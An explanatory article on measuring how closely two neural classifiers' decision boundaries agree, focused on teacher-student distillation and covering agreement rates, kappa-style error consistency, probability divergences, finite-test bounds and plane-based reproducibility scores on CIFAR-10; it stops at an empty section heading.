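# Measuring agreement between the decision boundaries of two neural classifiers

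## Decision boundaries, distillation and what it means for two networks to match

A neural classifier is a network that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. This divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each class, and the classifier's decision boundary is the surface where these regions meet. Comparing the boundaries of two classifiers is one way to check whether they have learned the same thing. The comparison matters most in distillation, where one network, the student, is trained to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. A student whose boundary lies close to its teacher's may have learned the teacher's particular way of classifying, or it may only have learned the same task from similar data. Telling these apart is hard partly because "the same" can refer to several properties, and two networks can share one without sharing the others.

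### From an input to a label

A photograph reaches the classifier as a long list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels. The network's layers transform this list step by step, and the last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, positive or negative, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials:

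pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k and pₖ its probability. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture to which a network assigns the probabilities 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. Logits of 3.58, 2.30, 1.10 and 0 would produce these values, since their exponentials are about 36, 10, 3 and 1, which add up to 50. The label is the class with the highest probability, here cat. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so this class also has the largest logit.

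Softmax outputs are probabilities in that they are positive and sum to one, but they need not match how often the network is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared an old five-layer network with a modern 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. The old network's average confidence (the probability it gave to its chosen label) was close to its accuracy. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy.

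### Regions and boundaries

The decision region of a class is the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to that class. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) studied the shape of these regions for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each of 1,000 pairs of images with the same label, they searched for a path between the two images along which the label never changed. They always found one, which suggests that each class has a single connected region. But the regions have complicated shapes. A blend of two images from one region stayed in that region about 80% of the time, while blends of five or more usually fell outside it.

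*Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) defines the decision boundary as the set of inputs where two or more classes tie for the highest logit. A tie below the highest logit doesn't count. If fox and dog have equal logits but cat is far ahead of both, a small change to the input leaves the label at cat. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) uses the same definition, with probabilities in place of logits, to study large language models. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) instead uses the labels, defining the boundary between two classes as the points where an arbitrarily small change can switch the label from one to the other. The two definitions give the same set except in contrived cases, such as when two classes tie across a whole region of inputs. If an input consists of d numbers, the boundary is a surface of d − 1 dimensions, so it is a curve in the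 plane when d = 2.

Most photographs lie very close to a classifier's decision boundary, so a slight alteration can push one across and change its label. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and showed that changes a person can hardly see could make an image network label a range of ordinary pictures "ostrich". A relatively large fraction of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely separate data. The same altered images can therefore fool two networks even if neither was trained to imitate the other.

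The boundary is also close to an image in many directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset related to CIFAR-100. They searched around each image for the closest boundary point, then for the closest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. For a network with ordinary training, the changes needed to cross the boundary became noticeable only beyond the fiftieth direction.

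Real images occupy a tiny part of the input space, and nearly all the rest holds images that look like noise (*The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning*, 2020). In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), Pope, Zhu and colleagues estimated that ImageNet pictures, each a list of 150,528 numbers, vary in only about 26 to 43 independent ways.

### Distillation

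Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and its usual form. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown that what a large ensemble (a group of models whose predictions are averaged) had learned could be transferred to a single small model. Hinton and colleagues suggested thinking of a network's knowledge as the mapping it has learned from inputs to outputs, rather than as the values of its parameters. A second network with a different design could then hold the same knowledge.

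On this view, the probabilities of the wrong classes are informative too. A network that recognises a picture of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a very small probability that is still many times larger than the one for "carrot". The correct label alone doesn't contain this information. But a confident teacher gives the wrong classes such small probabilities that they barely affect the student's training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided all logits by a number τ, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities without changing their order. *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) gives an example in which a temperature of 3 turns the probabilities 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 into 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14.

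The student then trains on a loss, a quantity that training tries to make small, with two parts:

Loss = α · H(y, s(1)) + (1 − α) · τ² · H(t(τ), s(τ))

Here y is the correct label, written as a probability of 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest. The teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature τ are t(τ) and s(τ). H is the cross-entropy, H(a, b) = −Σₖ aₖ log bₖ, which for a given a is smallest when b equals a. The first term rewards correct answers, the second rewards matching the teacher, and α, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

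Multiplying the matching term by τ² keeps its gradient, which determines how training adjusts each logit, from shrinking as the temperature rises. Without that factor, the gradient for the student's logit zₖ is (sₖ − tₖ)/τ. When τ is large, the probabilities also draw together, and the gradient becomes approximately (zₖ − vₖ)/(Nτ²), where vₖ is the teacher's logit and N is the number of classes, assuming each network's logits average zero. The same approximation shows that distillation at a high temperature trains the student to match the teacher's logits, with every class counting equally. A lower temperature puts more weight on the classes to which the teacher assigns high probability. This can suit a small student. Hinton and colleagues got their best results at temperatures between 2.5 and 4 when the student had only 30 units in each hidden layer.

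Their results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, made it plausible that a student can learn a great deal from its teacher. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, trained alone, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74 errors. In another run, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised most of the 3s in the test set, and after they raised its logit for 3 by a fixed amount, it recognised 98.6% of them. It could only have learned about 3s from the probabilities that the teacher gave to that class on images of other digits. However, these figures measure accuracy, and a student can recognise a 3 even if its decision boundary differs from its teacher's.

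Later researchers gave more direct reasons to expect the boundary itself to carry over from teacher to student. Cho and Hariharan (2019) pointed out in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* that if a teacher gives high probability to several classes, the image probably lies near the boundary between them. A student that copies the probabilities should therefore learn something about where that boundary runs. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, described this geometrically, with a circle around each training point whose radius is the point's distance from the teacher's boundary. A student trained only on labels can put its boundary anywhere that separates the classes, but one that has to reproduce the distances needs a boundary that just touches every circle.

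Ojha and colleagues turned this into a short proof for linear classifiers with two classes. Such a classifier computes a score, a weighted sum of m input numbers plus a constant, and the sign of the score decides the label. The weights and the constant make m + 1 unknowns. Labels only require the score to have the right sign at each training point, so if a straight boundary can separate the data, many different weights will work. Matching the teacher's score gives an exact equation at each point, and m + 1 points in general position leave one solution, the teacher's own weights and constant. With two input numbers, three points that do not lie on a line are enough. Deep networks are not linear and have far more parameters, so for them the proof is only an analogy.

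Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Knowledge Distillation with Adversarial Samples Supporting Decision Boundary*, reasoned from performance instead. A good classifier probably has a boundary close to the true one, so if distillation improves a student, it has presumably improved the boundary too. They also noted that earlier work had not explicitly addressed whether information about the boundary passes to the student. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, gave further reason to doubt that it does. They distinguished fidelity, which is how closely a student reproduces its teacher's outputs, from how well the student classifies new data. Students with the same architecture as their teacher are sometimes more accurate than the teacher. A perfect copy could not be, so in those cases distillation improved the student without making it match the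 teacher.

### Five senses of "the same"

Two classifiers can be the same in at least five senses:

1. Equal accuracy: they give the correct label on the same share of a test set.
2. Equal labels on a dataset: they give the same label to every input in the set, whether right or wrong.
3. Equal decision regions: they give the same label to every possible input, so that their boundaries coincide.
4. Equal probabilities everywhere: they give every class the same probability on every possible input.
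5. Equal internal computation: they arrive at their outputs through the same intermediate steps.

When the equality is exact, each sense implies all those above it in the list. None of the implications runs the other way.

Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still disagree on many inputs. If each mislabels 20 of 100 test images and they have no errors in common, they disagree on 40 images. In practice, according to *Anti-Distillation* (2020), copies of a model trained on the same data can have equal average accuracy but differ greatly on individual examples. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) calls such differences "churn" and traces them to sources of randomness such as the network's starting values and the order of the training data. Accuracy is also a weak guide to the boundary's position. Paiton and colleagues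 found that the training method affected the distance between images and the boundary much more than test accuracy did.

Two classifiers can assign the same label to every input in a dataset and still have different decision regions, because a dataset is finite. Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the dataset contains only 0 and 10. A classifier that switches class at 3 and one that switches at 7 agree on the whole dataset but disagree between 3 and 7. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, warn that high agreement may only reflect inputs that are easy to classify, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to reveal differences.

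Two classifiers can have the same decision regions but assign different probabilities. For example, if every logit of a classifier is multiplied by 3, the largest logit is still the largest on every input, so no label changes and the boundary stays where it was. But the probabilities for the cat picture go from 0.72, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.02 to about 0.98, 0.02, 0.0006 and 0.00002. This is the same as lowering the temperature to one third, and engineers routinely rescale logits this way to correct a network's confidence after training. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proved that, among methods that apply a linear formula to the logits, this rescaling is the only one that never changes a label. Methods outside that family can also preserve every label, for instance by varying the multiplier from one input to the next.

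Rescaling also shows a weakness in the argument from circles. A probability depends on how steeply the logits change as well as on the distance to the boundary, so two networks with the same boundary can give the same image very different probabilities.

Two networks can output equal probabilities but compute them differently. Similarly, one program can add two numbers and double the sum, while another doubles each number and then adds. The programs always give the same result, though their intermediate values can differ. Klabunde and colleagues likewise note that networks can produce similar outputs even when their representations (the patterns of activity in their inner layers) are dissimilar.

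Experiments on trained networks usually find only approximate agreement, and then the order of the list no longer holds. Suppose a teacher gives two classes the probabilities 0.505 and 0.495, and the student gives them 0.495 and 0.505. The labels differ, yet at temperature 1 the matching part of the distillation loss is only 0.0002 above its minimum. If the student instead gives the cat picture the probabilities from the tripled logits, its label is right, but the excess is about 0.65, over three thousand times as large. A student can therefore have a low loss and still misplace the boundary where the teacher's top two probabilities are nearly equal, or have a high loss even though its boundary matches the teacher's exactly.

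A network that takes 150,528 numbers as input has too many possible inputs to test them all. Researchers instead measure agreement on the inputs they have chosen, then infer whether the two networks agree across regions, compute the same function or share a common origin. Every method of comparing a student with its teacher depends on how much researchers can infer about one kind of match from another.

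## Agreement on test inputs

The simplest way to compare two classifiers is to run both on inputs that neither saw in training and count how often their labels match. The share of matches is called top-1 agreement, because only the highest-scoring class counts:

A = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ)]

Here f(xᵢ) and g(xᵢ) are the labels that the two networks give to the i-th of N inputs, and the bracket equals 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. The quantity 1 − A is called disagreement or churn. Researchers can compute both A and 1 − A without the correct labels or access to either network's internals, so they can compare models available only through an online service. Stanton and colleagues used top-1 agreement as one measure of a student network's fidelity to its teacher.

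Disagreement is the probability that a test input falls where the two networks' decision regions differ, so it depends on the inputs as well as the boundaries.

### What the accuracies already imply

Suppose the two networks have accuracies a and b. They are wrong on shares 1 − a and 1 − b of the inputs. Even if they never err on the same input, both are right on the remaining a + b − 1, and there they agree. There is also an upper limit. On at least |a − b| of the inputs, the more accurate network is right and the other is wrong, so they must disagree. Together:

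a + b − 1 ≤ A ≤ 1 − |a − b|

A network with 55% accuracy and one with 95% can agree on at most 60% of inputs. With accuracies of 75% and 95%, agreement has to lie between 70% and 80%, so 72% is close to the lowest possible value. Klabunde and colleagues describe a rescaled measure that accounts for these limits. It subtracts the smallest possible disagreement from the observed disagreement and divides by the width of the possible range. For 72% agreement, this gives (28 − 20)/(30 − 20) = 0.8, where 0 means the most agreement the accuracies allow and 1 means the least.

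Two networks that are each 99% accurate agree on at least 98% of inputs, even if they have no errors in common. High agreement between an accurate teacher and an accurate student therefore mostly shows that both learned the task. Only the few inputs that at least one of them gets wrong can reveal whether the student also picked up the teacher's peculiarities.

### Correcting for chance

Psychologists and doctors had a similar problem long before machine learning. Two people who sort the same items into categories will match on some of them by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond luck they achieved:

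κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals the agreement expected by chance, and negative when it is lower. Its value depends on how chance agreement is defined. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) adapted kappa to classifiers by recording only whether each answer was right or wrong. Observed agreement is then the share of inputs on which both networks are right or both are wrong. If their errors were independent, the expected share would be ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the networks' accuracies. They called the resulting kappa "error consistency".

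Two binary classifiers give the same label exactly when both are right or both are wrong. If each is 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of inputs. If they instead agree on 94%, then κ = (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.67. On 1,000 test inputs, each classifier then makes 100 errors, and they share 70 of them, compared with about 10 if the errors were independent.

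Cohen's original kappa compares the networks' labels and estimates chance agreement from how often each network uses each class. This chance level is much easier to exceed because it treats the two sets of labels as unrelated, as if neither network had used the image. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and two networks with 90% accuracy, independent errors and no favourite wrong answers. They agree on about 81% of inputs, but the agreement expected from class frequencies is only 10%. Cohen's kappa is therefore about 0.79, while error consistency is 0. Kappa is high only because both networks usually recognise the object.

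Error consistency (κ) records only whether each prediction is right or wrong, so two networks that label the same cat a fox and a dog count as agreeing. It also can't reach 1 unless the networks have equal accuracy. For the pair with accuracies of 75% and 95%, expected agreement is 72.5% and the highest possible agreement is 80%, so κ can't exceed about 0.27. If exactly one network makes no errors, κ is 0 regardless of the other's accuracy.

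*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gave kappa a more concrete meaning. It proved that kappa equals p when one classifier copies the other's answer with probability p and otherwise answers independently with the same accuracy. The 0.67 above is what one would see if a classifier copied two thirds of its answers. Two networks can reach the same kappa without any copying, for instance because the same images are hard for both. When accuracies differ, kappa depends on both the share of copied answers and the difference in accuracy. This difference has no effect if the classifier being copied is right exactly half the time, which for distillation would require a test set on which the teacher gets half the answers wrong.

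### How precise is a kappa?

Most published values of error consistency came without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues supplied one by bootstrapping. They repeatedly drew N inputs at random, with replacement, from the N test inputs and recalculated kappa each time. The middle 95% of the resulting values form a confidence interval.

The intervals were wide: in simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, they still spanned about 0.2 at 400 inputs. They were wider when accuracy was close to 0% or 100%. With few inputs, the estimates were also too low, because some random draws contain no errors from one of the networks and kappa then drops to 0. Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 inputs and a test on which accuracy is around 75%, and no more than 90%.

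They also reanalysed a benchmark that ranks 52 vision networks by how consistent their errors are with people's. The main finding, that people are more consistent with one another than networks are with people, still held. But every network's interval overlapped with its neighbour's in the ranking. A small difference between two students' kappas with the same teacher deserves similar caution, especially if the students rarely make mistakes.

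### Counting probabilities as well

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended error consistency so that it takes account of which wrong answer a model gives and how confident it is. They designed their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), for language models answering multiple-choice questions, and also gave a version for ordinary classifiers. It uses the same formula as kappa with new ingredients. For K classes:

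observed = average over inputs of Σₖ p₁(k) · p₂(k)

expected = p̄₁ · p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)/(K − 1)

The first line is the probability that the two models would match if each picked its label at random according to its own probabilities. In the second line, p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct class. The expected value is the probability of a match between two models that give the correct class p̄₁ and p̄₂ on every input and spread the rest evenly over the other classes.

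Suppose two ten-class networks are always fully confident, are right on the same 90% of inputs, and give different wrong labels on the other 10%. Their error consistency is 1, but their CAPA is only 0.47, because their observed agreement is 0.9 and the agreement expected by chance is about 0.811. CAPA would also be 1 if their wrong labels matched. With two classes and fully confident models, CAPA reduces to error consistency.

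But CAPA is a poor measure of fidelity. Consider a two-class network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on every input, and compare it with an exact copy of itself. The observed value is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The expected value is also 0.82, so CAPA is 0. CAPA detects whether two models do well and badly on the same inputs, and this network does equally well on all of them. A low CAPA is therefore not evidence that a student failed to match its teacher.

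### Labels against divergences

To measure how closely a student reproduces its teacher's probabilities, researchers more often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(t‖s) = Σₖ tₖ log(tₖ/sₖ)

Here t and s are the teacher's and student's probabilities for one input. The divergence is 0 when t and s are equal and positive otherwise. Fang and colleagues use this term in the distillation loss instead of the cross-entropy between teacher and student. The two choices train the student identically, because the KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus its minimum, which depends only on t.

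KL divergence changes if the teacher and student are swapped, and it is infinite if the student gives zero probability to a class to which the teacher gives a nonzero probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by averaging KL(t‖m) and KL(s‖m), where m = (t + s)/2. It is the same in either order and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69.

Like the distillation loss, neither divergence tracks the labels, as two examples with two classes show:

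| Teacher | Student | Same label? | KL divergence | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | No | 0.0008 | 0.0002 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.60, 0.40 | Yes | 0.46 | 0.14 |

Only the pair with the tiny divergence reveals a difference in where the boundaries run, because its input lies between them. The other pair matters more for judging whether the student learned the teacher's confidence.

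A low KL divergence limits label disagreement on inputs where the teacher's top two probabilities are far apart. If they differ by g, Pinsker's inequality implies that the student's label can differ from the teacher's only if the divergence is at least g²/2. For a gap of 0.5, this threshold is 0.125. If the divergence averages 0.001 over a test set, at most 0.8% of the inputs can reach that threshold, so at most 0.8% can have both a gap of at least 0.5 and different labels. The guarantee is almost useless near the teacher's boundary, where g is close to 0.

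Surrogate churn, another measure in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, lies between the two approaches. It divides each network's probabilities by that network's largest, raises the results to a power α, and takes half the sum of the absolute differences between the networks. At α = 1, the near-tie in the table scores 0.04 and the confident pair scores 0.33. At α = 100, the measure is almost the same as comparing labels, with the near-tie scoring 0.98 and the confident pair nearly 0.

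Divergences need a correction for accuracy too. Goel and colleagues point out that two accurate models tend to have a low Jensen–Shannon divergence because both put most of their probability on the correct answers. They considered a chance-corrected version of this divergence but left it as an open problem.

Networks from the same training procedure can also assign similar labels but differ in confidence. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* describes an experiment with 100 small networks trained to separate two CIFAR-10 classes. For each network, the researchers compared the distribution of its logit gap (the difference between its two logits) over 4,000 test images with the distribution for the average of the other 99 networks. Networks whose gaps were distributed like the average's usually had high accuracy and low churn. But networks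 with similar accuracy and churn could still have different distributions, and in one such pair, one network had low confidence on noticeably more images. Because the comparison pools all images, it would not distinguish two networks that have low confidence equally often but on different images.

### How much do separately trained networks agree?

Two networks agree a great deal even when neither imitates the other, so a student's agreement with its teacher is hard to interpret without knowing that baseline.

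Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet from different random starting points and calculated the share of networks that classified each image correctly. Most shares were close to 0 or 1, so nearly all the networks succeeded and failed on the same images. If their errors had been independent, the shares would have clustered around the networks' average accuracy. When the networks were wrong, they also mostly gave the same labels. In other experiments, networks trained on separate parts of a dataset still learned to classify the test images in almost the same order. Stronger architectures first learned the images that weaker ones had learned, then learned others.

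This similarity seems to come from combining neural networks with natural data. Hacohen and colleagues constructed artificial image sets that networks could learn, but separate training runs learned the examples in different orders. AdaBoost with simple linear classifiers, a different kind of learning algorithm, learned a natural dataset in quite a different order from the networks.

Geirhos and colleagues found high error consistency between networks with different designs. On 160 line drawings, the most consistent pair of networks they tested was DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, with a kappa of 0.793, even though the two have 121 and 18 layers and connect them differently. In all three experiments with altered images, networks were more consistent with one another than people were. Geirhos and colleagues took this to suggest that the networks use fairly similar strategies, but noted that similar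 errors are a necessary but not sufficient condition for a shared strategy.

Language models follow a related pattern. Goel and colleagues divided 130 of them into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models in the same group from other developers, to keep distillation from distorting the result. The more accurate models had higher CAPA, meaning their mistakes overlapped more even after correcting for accuracy.

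These results make agreement weaker evidence that one network copied another. The kappa of 0.67 between teacher and student is lower than the kappa between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, although the two values come from different tests and aren't directly comparable. It is more useful to compare the student's agreement with the teacher to that of networks that never had access to the teacher's outputs, using the same inputs.

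### Disagreement between training runs

Even two runs of the same training procedure produce classifiers that disagree on some inputs. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* calls this decision boundary variability and defines it as the probability that two runs give a random input different labels. Despite the name, this is ordinary disagreement and does not measure distance to the boundary.

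The researchers trained three architectures ten times each, under several training methods, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They estimated variability on 100,000 synthetic images per dataset, from a generator they had trained to imitate the originals. Variability was lower for more accurate networks. It fell as training went on and as the training set grew from 2,000 to 50,000 images. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes to its inputs, raised variability. When the researchers gave 20% of the training images wrong labels, variability fell, rose and then fell again during training, much as the test error did.

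Part of the link between disagreement and error follows from logic, because when two runs give an input different labels, at least one of them is wrong. Runs that disagree on 10% of inputs must therefore have an average error of at least 5%. The paper proves a slightly stronger bound, that the expected error is at least 1 − √(1 − V), where V is the variability. In this example, that is 5.1%. Low variability does not guarantee low error, since networks can all make the same mistakes.

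Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) give a theory of when separately trained models produce similar outputs in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*. They consider models that output a number and measure disagreement D as the average squared difference between two models' outputs. They compare both models with a hypothetical third, the average of the two.

Suppose that on some input, one model's output is 0.3 too high and the other's is 0.1 too low. Their average is 0.1 too high. The squared errors are 0.09 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.05, while the average model's squared error is only 0.01. The improvement of 0.04 is exactly a quarter of the squared difference between the outputs, 0.4² = 0.16. The same relation holds for every input, so:

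D = 4 × (mean error of the two models − error of their average)

Two models can therefore disagree a lot only if averaging them would remove a lot of error. The average of two networks with n units each is itself a network with 2n units, made by running the two side by side. If both networks have nearly the lowest error possible with n units, D is at most about four times the amount by which doubling the number of units could lower that error. For example, if doubling lowers the best achievable squared error from 0.050 to 0.049, D is at most about 0.004, which means the outputs typically differ by about 0.06 or less.

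The error can't fall below zero, so doubling the network's size can't keep reducing it by the same amount. At some size the improvement has to become small, and separately trained networks of that size have to agree closely. This holds even if the networks are inaccurate, have different weights and were trained on different examples, as long as the examples come from the same source. On this theory, good training should produce close agreement at a size where further growth brings little improvement, whether or not one network imitated the other.

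This theory is hard to apply to decision boundaries for two reasons. First, it assumes that training finds a nearly optimal network for its size, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. Second, although Eaton and colleagues extend it to models with several outputs, it limits the difference between outputs, not labels. Outputs of 0.51 and 0.49 therefore count as almost perfect agreement, even if they fall on opposite sides of the boundary.

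### What a finite test can rule out

Suppose a teacher and student agree on all 10,000 inputs in a test. If they disagreed on a share r of all inputs of this kind, the probability of seeing no disagreement in N independent draws would be (1 − r)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

If two networks agree on all 10,000 test inputs, the 95% upper confidence limit on their disagreement rate is about 0.03%, so they could still disagree on about 300 of the next million inputs. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million test inputs with no disagreements.

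The same formula gives a much looser bound for the inputs that matter most, which are those the teacher gets wrong. If the teacher is 99% accurate, it makes about 100 errors on the 10,000 inputs. A student that reproduces all 100 could still differ from the teacher on up to 3% of such inputs. The uncertainty is larger again when a test finds disagreements. For example, 60 disagreements in 1,000 inputs give an estimate of 6%, with a 95% interval from about 4.5% to 7.5%.

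All these figures assume that the test inputs are independent draws from one distribution and were not used to train or select the student. The figures apply only to that distribution. Hacohen and colleagues ran their 27 networks on random noise, computer-generated pictures, photographs of indoor scenes and ImageNet's own test images. The more closely the images resembled the training data, the more the networks agreed. A test on images similar to the training data therefore tends to overstate how well two networks would agree on other images.

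Two networks could agree on all 10,000 test photographs and still disagree on many adversarial examples that a person couldn't tell apart from the originals.

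## Comparing regions on planes through input images

A test set compares two classifiers only at isolated points. Comparing their decision regions also requires looking at the inputs between those points and measuring how much of that space the networks label differently. As with a test set, the result depends on how one samples the inputs.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Metric Topology of Deep Learning for Data Classification*, give an example with tiny networks that take two numbers as input. One pair disagreed on 14% of inputs when most were drawn from near the centre of a square, but on 8% when inputs were spread evenly over the square. Drawing evenly from all possible images would produce almost nothing but noise. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, instead drew their inputs from planes that pass through real images.

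### Building the planes

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Any three images that don't lie on one line define a plane in this space. The method has five steps:

1. Draw three images x₁, x₂ and x₃ at random from the training data.
2. Take v = x₂ − x₁ as one direction, and the part of x₃ − x₁ perpendicular to v as the other, u. Every point on the plane is then x₁ + a·v + b·u for some numbers a and b.
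3. Mark out a rectangle around the three images with a margin of about 10% on each side, and choose a grid of 2,500 points in it.
4. Run both networks on every point and count how often their labels match.
5. Repeat this for 500 triplets of images and average the results.

At a = 0.5 and b = 0, for example, the input is an even blend of the first two images and looks like a double exposure. The final average is the reproducibility score:

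R = average over planes of (matching points / 2,500)

R is an agreement rate, the fraction of points that both networks label the same way, although Somepalli and colleagues describe it as the "intersection over union" of two decision-boundary plots. To calculate a true intersection over union, one could treat each network's plot as a set of 2,500 point-label pairs. The two sets share 2,500R pairs and together contain 2,500(2 − R) different ones, so the ratio is R/(2 − R), and a score of 0.837 would become 0.72. This conversion is exact for a single plane, but averaging the ratio over many planes gives a slightly higher value if R varies between them. The two measures always rank pairs of plots in the same order, but readers who take 0.837 for a true intersection over union will overestimate how closely the networks match.

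### Why the planes pass through real images

Somepalli and colleagues also plotted planes through images made of random pixels. DenseNet labelled all of them "bird", and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, labelled them "frog" or "automobile". On such planes, agreement between two networks would be almost perfect if they defaulted to the same label and close to zero if they didn't, so measuring it would reveal little about their boundaries near photographs.

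They explain this uniformity with a lemma about smooth functions. Let f be one output of a network, between 0 and 1, for an image with n pixel values, also between 0 and 1. Suppose that f never changes faster than a fixed rate:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (L/√n) · ‖x − y‖

The longest diagonal of the space of images has length √n, so L limits how much f could change from one end of it to the other. Then for an image of random pixels, f lies within t of its median value with probability at least

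1 − L · exp(−2πnt²/L²) / (πt√n)

The proof relies on a property of high-dimensional cubes. If a set fills at least half the volume of a cube with sides of length 1, all but 0.03% of the cube lies within a distance of 1 from the set. This distance is short for CIFAR-10 images, whose cube has a diagonal of about 55. The images on which f is at or below its median fill at least half the cube, so almost every image is close to one of them. Since f can't rise much over a short distance, it is almost never far above its median. The same argument applied to the images on which f is at or above its median shows that f is almost never far below it.

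With n = 3,072 and L = 10, the formula guarantees that at least 92% of random images give an output within 0.1 of the median. But a trained network's output can change much faster than L = 10 allows. If changing an image by a distance of 0.5 can move a class's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, which is plausible for an adversarial example, then L is at least 89. The formula's lower bound is then negative, so it guarantees nothing. The plots of random images are therefore better evidence than the lemma for the claim that trained networks are nearly constant far from real photographs.

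### Scores on CIFAR-10

Somepalli and colleagues first compared networks with the same design but different random starting parameters. They trained the networks with Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), two common optimisers (rules for adjusting parameters during training). They also combined SGD with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which favours solutions where small changes to the parameters barely increase the loss.

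| Network | R with Adam | R with SGD | R with SGD and SAM | Test accuracy with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% | 95.3% |
| VGG-19 | 81.2% | 80.9% | 84.2% | 93.1% |
| ViT | 69.6% | 75.1% | 75.2% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 82.0% |

ResNet-18 and VGG-19 are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. MLP-Mixer divides the image into patches, as ViT does, but combines them more simply. SAM gave the highest score for all four designs, though ViT gained less than a tenth of a point over SGD alone. SGD gave more reproducible boundaries than Adam only for ResNet-18 and ViT, although Somepalli and colleagues conclude that it does so in general.

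Networks with different designs differed more. Convolutional networks had similar regions, whether or not they had skip connections (links that carry a layer's output past the next layers). The regions of ViT, MLP-Mixer and fully connected networks differed substantially from those of the convolutional networks and from each other. On one plane through images of an airplane, a frog and a bird, every run of ViT and MLP-Mixer produced a region labelled "automobile" that the convolutional networks lacked. Wider convolutional networks, which have more filters per layer, tended to be more reproducible, and the widest, a WideResNet, had the highest score.

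Somepalli and colleagues conclude that ResNet-18 and ViT make similar predictions on test data but have dramatically different decision boundaries. The networks' accuracies, 95.3% and 75.5%, don't support the claim of similar predictions, because they mean the two can agree on at most about 80% of test images. Some of the difference between their regions may therefore reflect how well each network had learned the task.

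The supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* compares the plane score with ordinary agreement between runs, measured on the 10,000 test images and on 100,000 altered versions of test images. The alterations included rotation, blurring and colour changes.

| Network | Test images | Altered test images | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 96.2% | 84.8% | 86.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
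| ViT | 86.9% | 78.4% | 75.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.6% | 69.9% | 66.5% |

All three measures ranked the four networks in the same order, so the planes added nothing to the ranking. They did reveal more disagreement than the unaltered test images, with two runs of ResNet-18 disagreeing on 16% of the points on planes and 4% of the test images. The planes also separated WideResNet from ResNet-18 by about 3 percentage points, compared with 0.3 on the unaltered test images. Altering the test images exposed about as much disagreement as the planes did, using inputs that a camera might produce.

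### Where reproducibility breaks down

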